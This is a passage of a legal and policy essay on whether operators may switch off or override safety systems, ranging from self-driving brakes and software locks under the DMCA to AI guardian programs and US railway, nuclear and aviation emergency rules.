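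A second system with different sensors, rather than a person, could detect that the first is outside its limits, and Amitai and Oren Etzioni have proposed AI programs that watch over other AI programs. But the second system has limits too, and its designers may have overlooked the same things as the designers of the first. The argument for leaving the last word to a person is strongest where the operator has information that the machine lacks. A nurse who has just seen a sensor fall off a patient, for example, can act on that information without understanding the monitor's software.

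### The same mistake everywhere

A driver who brakes badly endangers the people nearby, but a fault in braking software is present in every car that runs it. If drivers can't override the software, they all remain exposed to the fault until the manufacturer corrects it.

The average number of errors doesn't capture this difference. Two groups of 100,000 cars could each have about 100,000 incidents of braking for no reason in 100 days. In one group, each car has a separate 1% chance of an incident per day, so there are about 1,000 every day. In the other, a software fault lies dormant for 99 days and affects every car on the hundredth. That would overwhelm ambulances and hospitals that could cope with 1,000 incidents a day.

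On 19 July 2024, the company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for software that protects computers against attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer start up properly and fetch the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. It was an ordinary configuration file, so this was not an AI failure, but the incident shows how a strict ban on altering safety systems could do harm. If nobody outside CrowdStrike had been able to alter the protection, the repair would have taken much longer.

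Supporters of a lock can answer that it only has to apply to the operator. The manufacturer or a regulator could keep the power to switch off a faulty system everywhere as soon as the first reports came in, so a person would still have the last word, though not the person in the car. That helps when people discover a fault in time, but it doesn't help the first drivers the fault affects, who have only seconds to act and nobody to ask.

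A central switch also creates a new way for everything to fail together, and the more machines it can stop, the more an attacker gains by capturing it. In the June Commons debate on the British bill, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that hundreds of buses Norway and Denmark had imported from China turned out to have kill switches, which someone could potentially have used to stop whole public transport networks.

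### Someone has to answer

The remaining argument is about accountability. When a decision injures someone, the victim and the public want a person who can explain it, accept any blame, and pay compensation. Keeping a person in charge seems to ensure that someone can do these things, which software can't.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the blame for an accident falls on a person who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

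A case in Arizona partly fits the pattern. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, so there were grounds for blaming the driver. But Uber had designed the job, which was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, and people are known to be bad at that.

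Tschider argues that companies benefit from this arrangement and sometimes create it on purpose. A company may put a human in the loop because the work needs one or to catch malfunctions. It may also do so for legal protection, so that when something goes wrong it can point to a user who should have intervened.

American law can shift the risk of a failed safety system onto its user, because a victim's own carelessness reduces or removes the compensation. Suppose automatic brakes fail, the driver suffers a $100,000 loss, and a jury finds the driver 20% responsible for not reacting. Most states would reduce the award to $80,000. In the minority of states with the older rule of contributory negligence, the driver would get nothing. Contracts can shift the risk further by making customers promise to supervise a product they have no means of understanding.

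Tschider proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, meaning the people and companies who choose the data, design and train the system, test it, and decide how to manage it in use. Their choices determined how the system would behave, and they had time to think when making them. A statute would set duties for design, testing, governance and later review, and would let injured people sue a company that neglected those duties.

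If the law adopted this proposal, the argument from answerability would support human override much less, because a court can make a manufacturer explain and pay whether or not a driver could intervene. The remaining reason for override is the wish to have someone present who takes responsibility at the time, such as a doctor who tells a patient about a decision and can still change it. This reason is stronger in a hospital than in the half-second before a car crash.

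### Who pays when nobody may intervene

If the law banned drivers from overriding a safety system, it would be unfair to blame them for failing to override it. In the example with the failed brakes, the driver's 20% share depended on a duty to react, and without that duty the share should fall to zero. A ban on overriding would therefore remove at least one moral crumple zone. A ban only on disabling the system would not, because the driver would still be free to intervene in a particular case, and the manufacturer could still blame the driver for not doing so.

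The manufacturer or the public authority that imposed the ban should then pay for the damage. Existing law makes it difficult to get compensation from either. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Suppose a car brakes in front of a truck because its software has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. No law required that mistake, so the manufacturer must pay. But the victim may argue instead that the car should have let the driver cancel the stop. If the law forbade manufacturers to allow this, the manufacturer can answer that it was complying with the law.

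American manufacturers have a similar defence. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the driver of a 1987 Honda Accord sued because the car had no airbag. The federal safety standard had deliberately left manufacturers a choice between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that a state court could not take that choice away by awarding damages. If a federal standard forbade an override, a claim that a car should have had one would conflict with the standard even more directly.

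That leaves the authority, but governments are usually hard to sue over policy decisions, and a federal statute protects the US government when its officials exercise discretion. A fair ban on overriding would therefore have to include compensation. Since the late 1980s, a US federal programme has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, funded by a tax on each dose. Similarly, a small charge on every car with a braking system that drivers cannot override could pay for the accidents that this restriction causes.

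Sobel's amendment would let a company ask the High Court for compensation, or to cancel the measure, if the minister shut down its systems on suspicion of an offence. A driver whom the law had forbidden to intervene has at least as good a claim to a remedy as a company whose data centre the minister had shut down by mistake.

Compensation doesn't settle everything. Some victims want to see a guilty person punished, and paying them from a fund punishes nobody. If the driver has died, the fund can pay only the family.

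### Breaking the ban in a real emergency

Someone who overrode a locked system to save a life could try to rely on necessity, a defence for people who break a law to prevent something worse. English courts have accepted a version of it in traffic cases. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said he had driven his stepson to work because his wife threatened to kill herself if he didn't. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury should have been allowed to consider this defence. The defendant must have reasonably believed that someone faced death or serious injury, and must have responded reasonably and proportionately.

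In the United States, the Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a basis for parts of their criminal law, allows a defence of necessity when the harm avoided was greater than the harm the broken law aims to prevent. The defence isn't available if the legislature has plainly ruled it out or has already made exceptions for that kind of situation. The wording of a ban therefore matters. If the ban doesn't mention emergencies, a court can excuse a driver who cancelled an automatic stop as a truck came up behind, but if the legislature debated an exception for such drivers and refused it, the court may have to convict.

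The driver would also have to defend the belief that an override was necessary. The prosecutor would point out that the ban exists because the system is usually right when drivers disagree with it. The driver would then need evidence about this particular case, such as a recording that shows the empty road ahead and the truck behind. A general distrust of the machine would not be enough. Necessity also would not excuse an owner who switched off the automatic brakes in the driveway in case they malfunctioned later, because no emergency existed yet.

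Even where the defence of necessity applies, it protects against a criminal conviction but not always against a claim for damages. In a Minnesota case from 1910, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. The court thought they were right to do so but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock. An operator who has two seconds to act may also hesitate, knowing that a court will examine the choice a year later. And the defence doesn't help when a safety system physically can't be overridden. A driver whose car has no means of overriding the brakes has broken no law, but still cannot move the car out of the truck's way.

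### The right to stop and the right to carry on

People who favour a ban on disabling safety systems can accept much of this and still argue that a right to stop the machine does not imply a right to run it without its safety systems. Unfamiliar conditions and faults that occur everywhere at once are good reasons to let the operator stop the machine, but they don't justify letting the operator keep running it with less protection.

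The reply works well for a machine that people can safely stop and do without for a while. It does not settle the question of overriding, because parking the car tomorrow doesn't help a driver whose brakes have just engaged in front of a truck. It is also much weaker for activities that have to continue. Waterworks staff can't cut off a city's water because they distrust a pressure monitor. If a faulty monitor is making things worse, they need permission to switch it off and keep the water running, and rules for guarding against the danger in the meantime.

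## The objection from ownership and power

Someone can accept that a machine brakes better than any driver and still object to locking its software, because whoever writes the software decides what the car does and the owner can't change it. The writer Cory Doctorow raised this objection in the *Guardian* in late 2015, and the economist Joshua Gans answered him on a blog.

### Doctorow and Gans

Doctorow thought the main question about self-driving cars was whether anyone should be able to lock owners out of their cars' software. A popular puzzle at the time was whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save several other people. He thought this missed the point, because an owner who disliked the manufacturer's answer could reprogram the car.

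In Digitopoly's *Who should control your car's software*, Gans summarises Doctorow's argument that locks don't work because people can break the lock on any device, and that a law against doing so mainly stops businesses from helping them. Before the British telecoms regulator clarified in 2002 that unlocking a mobile phone was legal, people downloaded software to do it or found an illegal trader. Afterwards they could have it done at a newsagent. Doctorow concludes that self-driving cars "will never be safe" if their safety depends on nobody being able to reconfigure them without the manufacturer's approval.

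He also thinks locks are dangerous in themselves. A mechanism that keeps owners out of the software gives access to anyone who captures it, such as a criminal who hijacks the car or a state that spies on the driver. The owner then can't repair the software and may not even notice the intrusion. Techdirt's *If We're Not Careful, Self-Driving Cars Will Be The Cornerstone* raises the same worry about driverless taxis, whose passengers could neither change nor check the software while the fleet's owner could override it. An insurer might insist on an emergency brake for passengers, like the one on London's Tube trains, or might forbid one. The article adds that the police may want to pull a car over remotely.

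The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with much of this, writing in *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things* (2015) that digital locks meant to restrict owners don't work and create new vulnerabilities. But he expected that "we" would want machines whose owners can't make certain changes, and he considered the problem unsolved.

Gans starts from externalities, the effects of a decision on people who have no part in it. Suppose society wants cars to save as many lives as possible. Each owner has a reason to reprogram the car to put its own passengers first, so cars will follow the rule only if owners can't change it. The law often takes control away from people in such situations. Gans treats clumsy reprogramming separately, because liability can deal with some of it. Apple tries to keep customers from altering their iPhones and voids the warranty of those who do.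 Carmakers could offer the same terms, as long as the owner's changes don't endanger anybody else.

Automated cars also have to predict one another's behavior. If an owner has altered one of them, the others need that information, much as people would drive differently if they knew that the drivers around them were drunk. Gans therefore wants owners who control their software to disclose their changes, but he acknowledges that an owner with something to hide can reprogram the disclosure too.

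He ends by conceding to Doctorow that if locks really are futile and dangerous, owners should keep control, as they do with today's cars. But self-driving cars may then save far fewer lives than technologists hope.

The futility argument proves less than Doctorow wants, though. Suppose that 20% of owners would disable automatic braking if it were easy, and 1% would break a lock to do so. The lock would fail in Doctorow's sense, but it would still prevent most of the disabling and probably most of the harm. A lock would be useless only where one person who got past it could do enormous damage, or where every machine has to behave as the others expect.

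### What a lock consists of, and what it costs

A modern lock usually starts with signed software. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. A chip in the car checks the signature with a matching public key and blocks any software the manufacturer hasn't signed. The owner can't install a correction from anyone else, even a good one. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to sign corrections. This matters more as software takes over mechanical functions. A farmer who likes the automatic steering on new tractors told the podcast 99% Invisible that everything he touches on them works through electronics and software.

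A film player has to hide the key that decodes the film, because the lock fails once the owner finds it. A car that checks software signatures doesn't need to contain a secret, because the signing key stays with the manufacturer, which could publish all the braking software without weakening the lock. Schneier's comparison of safety locks with the locks on films is therefore a little unfair. In practice, manufacturers usually keep the code secret anyway, and people can still get around the check if it contains a bug.

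Remote updates let the manufacturer repair a fault overnight, but also let it change a product after selling it. During Hurricane Irma in 2017, Tesla temporarily increased the range of some cars in Florida whose batteries it had restricted through software. This was kind, but it showed that Tesla could decide remotely how far a customer's car would drive. As with a central kill switch, an attacker who captured the update system and its signing key could reach every car at once. In response to a version of this danger, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed restricting connected-car technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, and it adopted a final rule in January 2025.

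A manufacturer can also use a lock for purposes other than safety. In 2023 the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector reported that trains built by the company Newag contained code that stopped them from running after they had been in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers.

The legal part of the lock is a ban on circumvention, which in the United States is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Congress passed it to protect films, music and other works from copying. Software is also copyrighted, so breaking the lock on a car's software can be illegal even if the owner copies nothing and breaks no other law. The same provision protects both a lock that keeps the brakes working and one that makes a printer reject other companies' ink.

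In *Tools vs uses* (Pluralistic, March 2026), Doctorow gives the penalty as up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. He doesn't mention that these criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain. An owner who tinkers at home is more likely to face a civil lawsuit, though that risk can still deter people from trying.

### The American exemptions

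Every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban. The first exemption for vehicle repair, in 2015, covered owners but not people working on their behalf, as the car-parts trade association SEMA reported at the time. The Office later let owners have others do the repairs, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Copyright Office to Exempt Repairers from Software Anti-Circumvention Prohibition* (2018).

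The current rules, in the Federal Register (2024), allow people to break a software lock on a lawfully acquired vehicle when they need to do so to diagnose or repair one of its functions, or to make a "lawful modification" to it. A new exemption lets owners and lessees read, store and share the vehicle's operating data. Carmakers opposed it, partly for safety and privacy reasons. Neither exemption protects anyone from other laws, including the regulations of the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

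The exemption covers only "lawful" modifications, which leaves room for a compromise between Doctorow and Gans. If Congress forbade owners to disable automatic braking, the exemption would no longer cover doing so, but owners could still open the software to repair the car or find out why it brakes for shadows. The federal ban on making safety equipment inoperative does not currently apply to an owner working alone.

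Security researchers have their own exemption. They must act in good faith, on a device they have lawfully acquired or with the permission of whoever owns or operates the system, and in an environment designed to avoid harm. They must use their findings mainly to improve security or safety. Even then, they may be liable under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Tushnet's *Washington Post explains how the DMCA will kill your family* quotes a *Washington Post* article in which the industry says the copyright law protects consumers from car hackers, while researchers complain that it mostly suppresses embarrassing discoveries.

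The Volkswagen scandal offers evidence for both sides. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption for vehicle software because owners might use it to weaken their cars' emission controls. Two months later, the agency announced that Volkswagen itself had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Secrecy had helped the manufacturer do what the agency feared owners would do. But researchers exposed the high emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the code, so regulators can learn a lot about a locked machine from how it behaves.

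AI researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 so that they could test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit and other harmful output. The Copyright Office refused, finding that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own online platforms. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Office, who said the refusal was not a judgement on the merits of the research. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not copyright law allows the research, so outsiders who want a right to examine its safeguards need a different law.

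Doctorow now complains that the exemptions cover uses but not tools. Section 1201 separately forbids anyone to supply technology or services designed primarily for circumvention, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, and an exemption is no defence to that. An owner may in principle unlock a car, but nobody may sell the owner a program made for the purpose. Doctorow recalls that in a 2003 debate in Oslo, the minister responsible for Norway's version of the law confirmed that blind people could break the locks on e-books but nobody could give them the software to do it. Doctorow goes too far when he says that a mechanic has no right to unlock a customer's car, because the 2018 change was meant to allow that. However, the ban on supplying services makes the legal position of a mechanic who advertises unlocking less certain.

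Keeping the exemptions in force takes a lot of work. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg counted 96 participants, most with no direct financial interest in the result, and more than 1,000 pages of submissions in the 2024 round. He also found 34 lawsuits with a claim under the ban on circumvention. Only 12 had much to do with the ban's purpose, and all 12 also included an ordinary copyright claim. Weinberg would abolish the ban, or apply it only where somebody infringes copyright. His count doesn't measure how many people the ban deterred without a lawsuit, but it suggests that copyright owners would lose little from either change.

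On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every exemption until October 2030 except the one for medical device repair, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That exemption has to go through the full procedure because opponents objected, even though a federal appeals court had rejected a challenge from two industry groups in September, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports. In the previous round, opponents argued that the exemption undermined the Food and Drug Administration's standards for maintaining equipment used on patients. The Office answered that it generally considers only copyright. That is reasonable for a copyright office, but it makes copyright law a poor way to decide which safety systems people may switch off.

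### Punishing afterwards or preventing beforehand

Doctorow's view fits an old liberal principle that the law should usually punish people who do harm and leave everyone else free to act. Shops, for example, sell kitchen knives without asking buyers why they want them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warned that governments can abuse their power to prevent crime far more easily than their power to punish it. For poisons, which have innocent uses as well as murderous ones, Mill accepted warning labels and a register of buyers. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

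The principle has practical advantages. A court that judges a crash afterwards knows whether the driver had a good reason to switch off the automatic brakes, whereas a legislator has to imagine all the reasons in advance and a designer has to build them into the machine. Mill also allowed special restrictions on people already convicted of violence while drunk. Many American states similarly make convicted drunk drivers install a device that tests their breath before the engine starts.

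Punishment and damages work badly if the harm is larger than the person responsible can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Consider an uninsured haulage company that saves $1,000 a year by disabling a safety system. Disabling it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a crash that does $20 million of damage, so the expected harm is $2,000. A company that could pay the full sum would leave the system on. A company with only $2 million to lose has an expected liability of $200, so it gains $800 a year by disabling the system. A richer company might do the same if victims could prove what happened in only 40% of cases, because its expected liability would then be $800.

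Insurance changes the calculation because an insurer can pay the victims and refuse to cover companies that disable the system. But the insurer has to be able to check whether a company has disabled it, which raises Gans's disclosure problem again.

Irreversible harm is another reason for prevention, because compensation cannot bring back a dead pedestrian. It also matters whether the victim accepted the risk. None of these conditions makes a lock necessary by itself. European law on speeding shows how legislators can weigh them. Heavy trucks must have a device that limits them to 90 km/h. New cars must have a system that warns drivers or slows them down at the speed limit, but drivers can override it or turn it off. Speeding cars also kill other people, but the law relies mainly on fines for them and imposes the hard limit on trucks, which do more damage in a crash.

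There is a decent case for preventing people from switching off automatic braking, because the harm is irreversible and falls on others. The argument that drivers couldn't pay the damages is weaker, because most have insurance and many cars record whether the system was on. The case for prevention is stronger on all these grounds for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, as long as its safeguards actually prevent such help.

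### Which locks the objection defeats

The law could require owners to leave the safety system on, which is a middle course between making them pay for harm afterwards and making the system impossible to switch off. It can punish an owner for driving on a public road with the brakes disabled, before anybody is hurt, without locking the software. The owner could still read the software, repair it, and change it on a private track. Researchers could examine it, and nobody would need a remote key. Most of Doctorow's objection doesn't apply to such a rule. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because an inspector may see the car only once a year.

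If that is too weak, a legislature could require manufacturers to build in a lock but restrict what they can do with it. The law could make them publish the safety software, since a signature check still works when the code is public. The lock could cover only the braking function, so that a manufacturer couldn't use it to reject cheap spare parts and the police couldn't use it to stop the car. The car could also accept only updates signed by both the manufacturer and a public authority, though that would slow urgent repairs after a mistake like CrowdStrike's faulty update. Owners would also need somewhere to challenge the lock when it malfunctions.

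Giving the state a key creates a different concentration of power. The state may be the operator that wants fewer restrictions, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The power to grant exceptions can also pass to someone else. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give more authority over copyright to a Register whom the president appoints. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026) opposes the change. Two keys are safer than one only while their holders are independent of each other.

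These restrictions answer the objection to locks that are secret, impossible to challenge or under one party's control. They don't satisfy someone who thinks owners should decide what runs on their own machines, as Doctorow argued again on Pluralistic in 2026. Even Gans's modest demand for disclosure may require a chip that reports changes truthfully against the owner's wishes, so someone else would still control a small part of the car. That complaint is serious when it concerns a printer, but much less persuasive when it concerns a two-tonne car in a street full of people.

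Rejecting a law against switching off AI safety systems also wouldn't leave the decision to owners, because manufacturers can still lock the systems. Honda and Microsoft built such locks without a law requiring them. A statute could give owners more control than they have now by listing the few functions a manufacturer may lock and requiring a permanent off switch for the rest.

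## The case for a ban with exceptions

Even a law that locks only a few functions has to provide for malfunctions. Waterworks staff may need to switch off a faulty pressure monitor, for example, and a driver may need to cancel a false stop. Supporters of the fourth position would forbid operators to disable safety systems, and sometimes to override them, but the law would also specify who may depart from the ban, in what circumstances, and what that person must do afterwards.

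### A guardian that can overrule the driver

In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, treat the question as a choice between locking safety systems and letting people override them. They imagine a passenger in a driverless car who sees people trapped in a burning car at the roadside. Without an override, the passenger's car drives past. People may also want to slow down to enjoy the scenery, or break the speed limit to reach a hospital. But drunk or furious people would use the same override to drive dangerously.

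The Etzionis share the liberal preference for punishing misuse afterwards, but make an exception for modifications that would cause great harm. Their example is driving without a seat belt, an odd choice because the person not wearing it is most at risk.

The Etzionis' solution is a second program, which they call an AI guardian, that checks that the program driving the car stays within the law. Passengers may override the driving program whenever they like, but if they then do something dangerous, the guardian takes over, steers to the side of the road and stops. The Etzionis conceded in 2016 that programs might not yet be able to do this. Some cars now perform a simpler version of the manoeuvre, stopping by themselves when the driver no longer responds.

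The guardian's task is easiest when the right response doesn't depend on people's motives. When the passenger wants to stop and help at the burning car, the guardian only has to check that it is safe to stop there. The trip to the hospital is harder, because a father driving at 150 km/h with a dying child looks much like a drunk driving at the same speed. The guardian could let everyone go slightly over the speed limit but not far over it, but then it would sometimes pull over the father.

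An example with invented numbers shows what a guardian could add. Suppose that people override a system 100 times, that 30 of these overrides are justified, and that allowing an unjustified override or blocking a justified one does 10 units of harm. Without a ban, the 70 unjustified overrides do 700 units of harm. A complete ban blocks the 30 justified overrides, which does 300 units of harm. A guardian that stops 80% of the unjustified overrides and 10% of the justified ones allows 14 unjustified overrides and blocks 3 justified ones, which does 170 units of harm.

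If the guardian uses the same cameras as the driving program, it misses the same obstacles and classifies a passenger's swerve to avoid one as reckless. If it therefore blocks 80% of the justified overrides too, it wrongly blocks 24 overrides and wrongly allows 14, at a total cost of 380, which is worse than a complete ban. A guardian is worth having only if it can tell good overrides from bad ones, and for that it probably needs information the driving program lacks.

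US nuclear law already accepts a machine in a similar role. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, which apply to a newer class of reactor licence, let a plant adjust its output to follow demand for electricity if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a human operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. The automated systems do not need to use AI.

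### Who checks the guardian?

Etzioni and Etzioni quote the old question of who will guard the guardians and admit they have no new answer. The best they can hope for is that every smart machine will have an easy-to-find off switch that gives people ultimate control over both the operating program and its guardian.

This seems to contradict the idea that nobody may override the guardian, which the Etzionis address in their last footnote. People are subject to the car's monitoring program as long as they drive it, but they can escape it at any time by letting the car idle or not using it. So the Etzionis would forbid disabling the guardian but guarantee everyone the right to a shutdown. The switch has to stop both programs together, like a kill switch that stops an AI model and its filter.

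An off switch protects people from a bad safety system, but it doesn't help anyone find out that the system is bad. If the system wrongly forces a driver onto the hard shoulder, the driver can get out and walk, but the system will make the same mistake with the next driver.

The Etzionis say that regulators can't certify a self-driving car once and then trust it, because its software keeps learning on the road. The same is true of a guardian that learns, and the Etzionis expect guardians to become smarter along with the programs they monitor. A guardian that enforced only a few fixed limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance, would handle fewer situations, but a laboratory could test it before sale and the result would still hold a year later. This simpler kind seems better if the law forbids people to override it.

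They also think guardians are more trustworthy than human inspectors because programs have no interests, but the companies that write the programs do. A carmaker that supplied both programs would be reluctant to sell a guardian that often decided for the customer and against the car. Legislators could require a different supplier for the guardian, or make the manufacturer publish how often the guardian overrules people and how often it turns out to be wrong.

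### Giving the person a job

More than forty US government policies require human involvement in decisions made with algorithms. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), argues that a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone, such as a clumsy handover at a critical moment. Legislators who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses tend to add a person and assume that the two will combine their strengths.

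Crootof and colleagues first recommend that legislators say what the person is there to do. Someone whose job is to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision to the people it affects must understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. Other people are there to slow a process down, to keep their jobs, or to take the blame. If the law requires a human at the wheel of an automated truck, it matters a great deal which of these roles the legislature had in mind. Where legislators won't decide, Crootof and colleagues would make companies declare the person's role. Companies that can defend their answer would get lighter supervision, and those that refuse to give one would be fined.

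Legislators can decide which exceptions a ban needs by looking at what the person in a control room is there to do. Someone who is there to catch the safety system's mistakes can't do that job if the law forbids overriding the system, so the law needs an exception for them. No exception is necessary for someone who is there only to greet passengers and report breakdowns. A problem arises when a company officially gives someone the job of catching mistakes but in practice has them only greet passengers and report breakdowns.

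They also tell legislators to consider the context, such as the kind of harm at stake and the person's abilities. Their third recommendation is to regulate the person and machine as a whole, including the screens, training and working hours. US railway rules do this for systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the train driver actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the driver must act, and provide feedback on what the system has done and why. The display may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance, so that somebody can later compare them with experience.

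By this standard, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act did badly. It gave some duties to the companies that build a system and others to the organisations that use it, so nobody was responsible for the combination. The user organisations only had to follow the manual. The final Act partly fixed this by requiring them to assign competent overseers.

This approach takes a lot of regulatory work. The examples that *Humans in the Loop* praises come from railways, reactors and medical devices, where failures can kill people and specialised agencies write the rules. The US nuclear regulator's guidelines on control-room design alone are 563 pages long. Regulators won't write that much for every chatbot filter, so legislators would need something much shorter for most AI products.

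### Three American rules

Legislators have written exceptions of this kind for decades, mostly for machines without AI. Three examples in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the official collection of US agencies' rules, differ in how much they leave to the judgment of the person at the scene.

The railway rule is the strictest. It covers locomotive equipment that checks whether the driver is awake and obeying signals. A typical device, the alerter, sounds a warning and then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. In 1987 a freight train ran through a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Somebody had taped over a warning whistle in the freight locomotive's cab. A year later Congress passed a law that raised the maximum penalties and made individuals liable for wilful violations, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's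 *Statement of Agency Enforcement Policy on Tampering*. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Tampering with safety and operational monitoring devices*, requires the Secretary of Transportation to prohibit wilful tampering.

The resulting rule has three parts. An individual may not wilfully disable a device. Nobody may knowingly operate a train whose leading locomotive has a disabled device, or permit others to do so, even if someone else disabled it. The railway company is liable if such a train runs, whether or not its managers knew.

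The nuclear rule, section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency. The licence's technical specifications require the plant to keep its safety equipment working, so the exception can cover disabling a safety system. The third rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, from the same code, makes the pilot the final authority on operating the aircraft.

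| | Railway tampering | Nuclear emergency | Pilot's emergency authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 49 CFR 218.51–218.61 | 10 CFR 50.54(x)–(z) | 14 CFR 91.3 |
| Who is bound | Railway companies, and individuals who disable a device, run the train or let others run it | The company that holds the plant's licence | The pilot in command |
| Exception | Listed situations, for example when the locomotive is in tow or is not leading the train; no general exception for emergencies | The public needs immediate protection, and no action within the licence that would protect it as well is immediately apparent | An in-flight emergency requires immediate action; the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires |
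| Who approves | Nobody case by case, since the rule lists the situations | At least a licensed senior operator, before the action | The pilot alone |
| What must be reported | If an alerter or dead man's pedal is defective, a designated officer must hear of it at the first point of communication | The plant must notify the regulator immediately | A written report if the aviation authority asks for one; air traffic control must hear as soon as possible of a departure from its clearance |
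| Penalty | A civil penalty; individuals whom the agency finds unfit can also lose the right to do safety-sensitive railway work | None for a reasonable departure; the regulator can act against an unreasonable one | The rule states none; a pilot who had no emergency faces the usual penalties for breaking flight rules |

The duty to tell air traffic control comes from FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of the agency's manual for pilots.

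The railway rule doesn't need a general emergency exception because a train can usually stop. If a device that enforces signals fails during a trip, other railway regulations let the crew switch it off and continue, but only at reduced speed and only to a place where they can report the failure. The lower speed makes up for some of the lost protection. The same approach would suit many AI systems. A company whose filter had failed might keep its model running for simple tasks but switch off the tools that let it act on other computers.

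An aircraft can't stop in the air, and often nobody else knows what is happening on board, so it makes sense to trust the pilot. It also helps that pilots share the danger. But US law gives nearly the same authority to the remote pilot of a small drone, who is safe on the ground. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency*, the remote pilot may break any of the drone rules to the extent necessary to meet an emergency.

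### Why the nuclear regulator gave up an absolute ban

Until the early 1980s, operators of US nuclear plants had to obey their licence without exception. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to see this as dangerous. Denton (1982), who directed the NRC office responsible for reactors, set out its reasons in *Publication of Proposed Rule on Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications*.

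The main example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors of this type have accumulators, which are tanks of water under pressurised nitrogen that empty into the reactor automatically if its pressure drops too far. During the accident, the safest action was to disable this safety system, because the crew needed to isolate the tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this when the plant got its licence, and its legally binding technical specifications prohibited it.

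Denton also describes emergencies in which several pieces of equipment fail at once and the written procedures contradict each other. A routine test might fall due during an accident, distract the crew and take equipment they needed out of service. Even then, plant staff were "understandably reluctant" to break the terms of their licences.

The regulator wanted the exception to stay rare. A plant that had time to amend its licence in the ordinary way had to do so. The regulator would review each departure carefully and expected to disagree with some, but it would punish a plant only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances. It gave hardly any guidance in the proposal on what counts as reasonable, and asked the public for suggestions.

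Three Mile Island also illustrates the risk of an exception. Earlier in the same accident, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, which badly damaged the reactor. An exception broad enough to let a crew isolate the accumulators could also lead a crew into a mistake like that one. The requirement that a second person agree is meant to separate the two cases.

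### A second person's consent

A review after the accident had recommended that the most senior people available from both the company and the regulator should have to approve any departure. The regulator refused to take part, arguing that requiring its staff's approval would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the government, and that whichever official was on site might know too little to judge. It left the decision to the plant, but required approval from at least a licensed senior operator.

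Commissioner Victor Gilinsky gave a good reason for that minimum. As he understood it, senior operators, unlike ordinary reactor operators, were trained in why the technical specifications exist. On this view, expertise matters more than rank in deciding who must consent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since interpreted its rule in a way that weakens this safeguard. In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft published for comment, it explained that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. These managers need neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of somebody who has one, although they are the people most likely to be thinking about the cost of a shutdown. An industry template had required both signatures, and the Commission allowed companies to keep that practice but did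 not require it.

Requiring a second person's consent can fail in other ways. That person may be a subordinate who doesn't dare refuse, or may have had twenty requests that month and sign whatever the first person suggests. A driver is often alone, and has no time to ask anyone when a decision must be made in half a second. Consent suits slow decisions, such as whether to switch off a model's filters for a research project. It could come from someone at another company, which would at least remove the problem of rank.

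### Time limits and the automatic return to "on"

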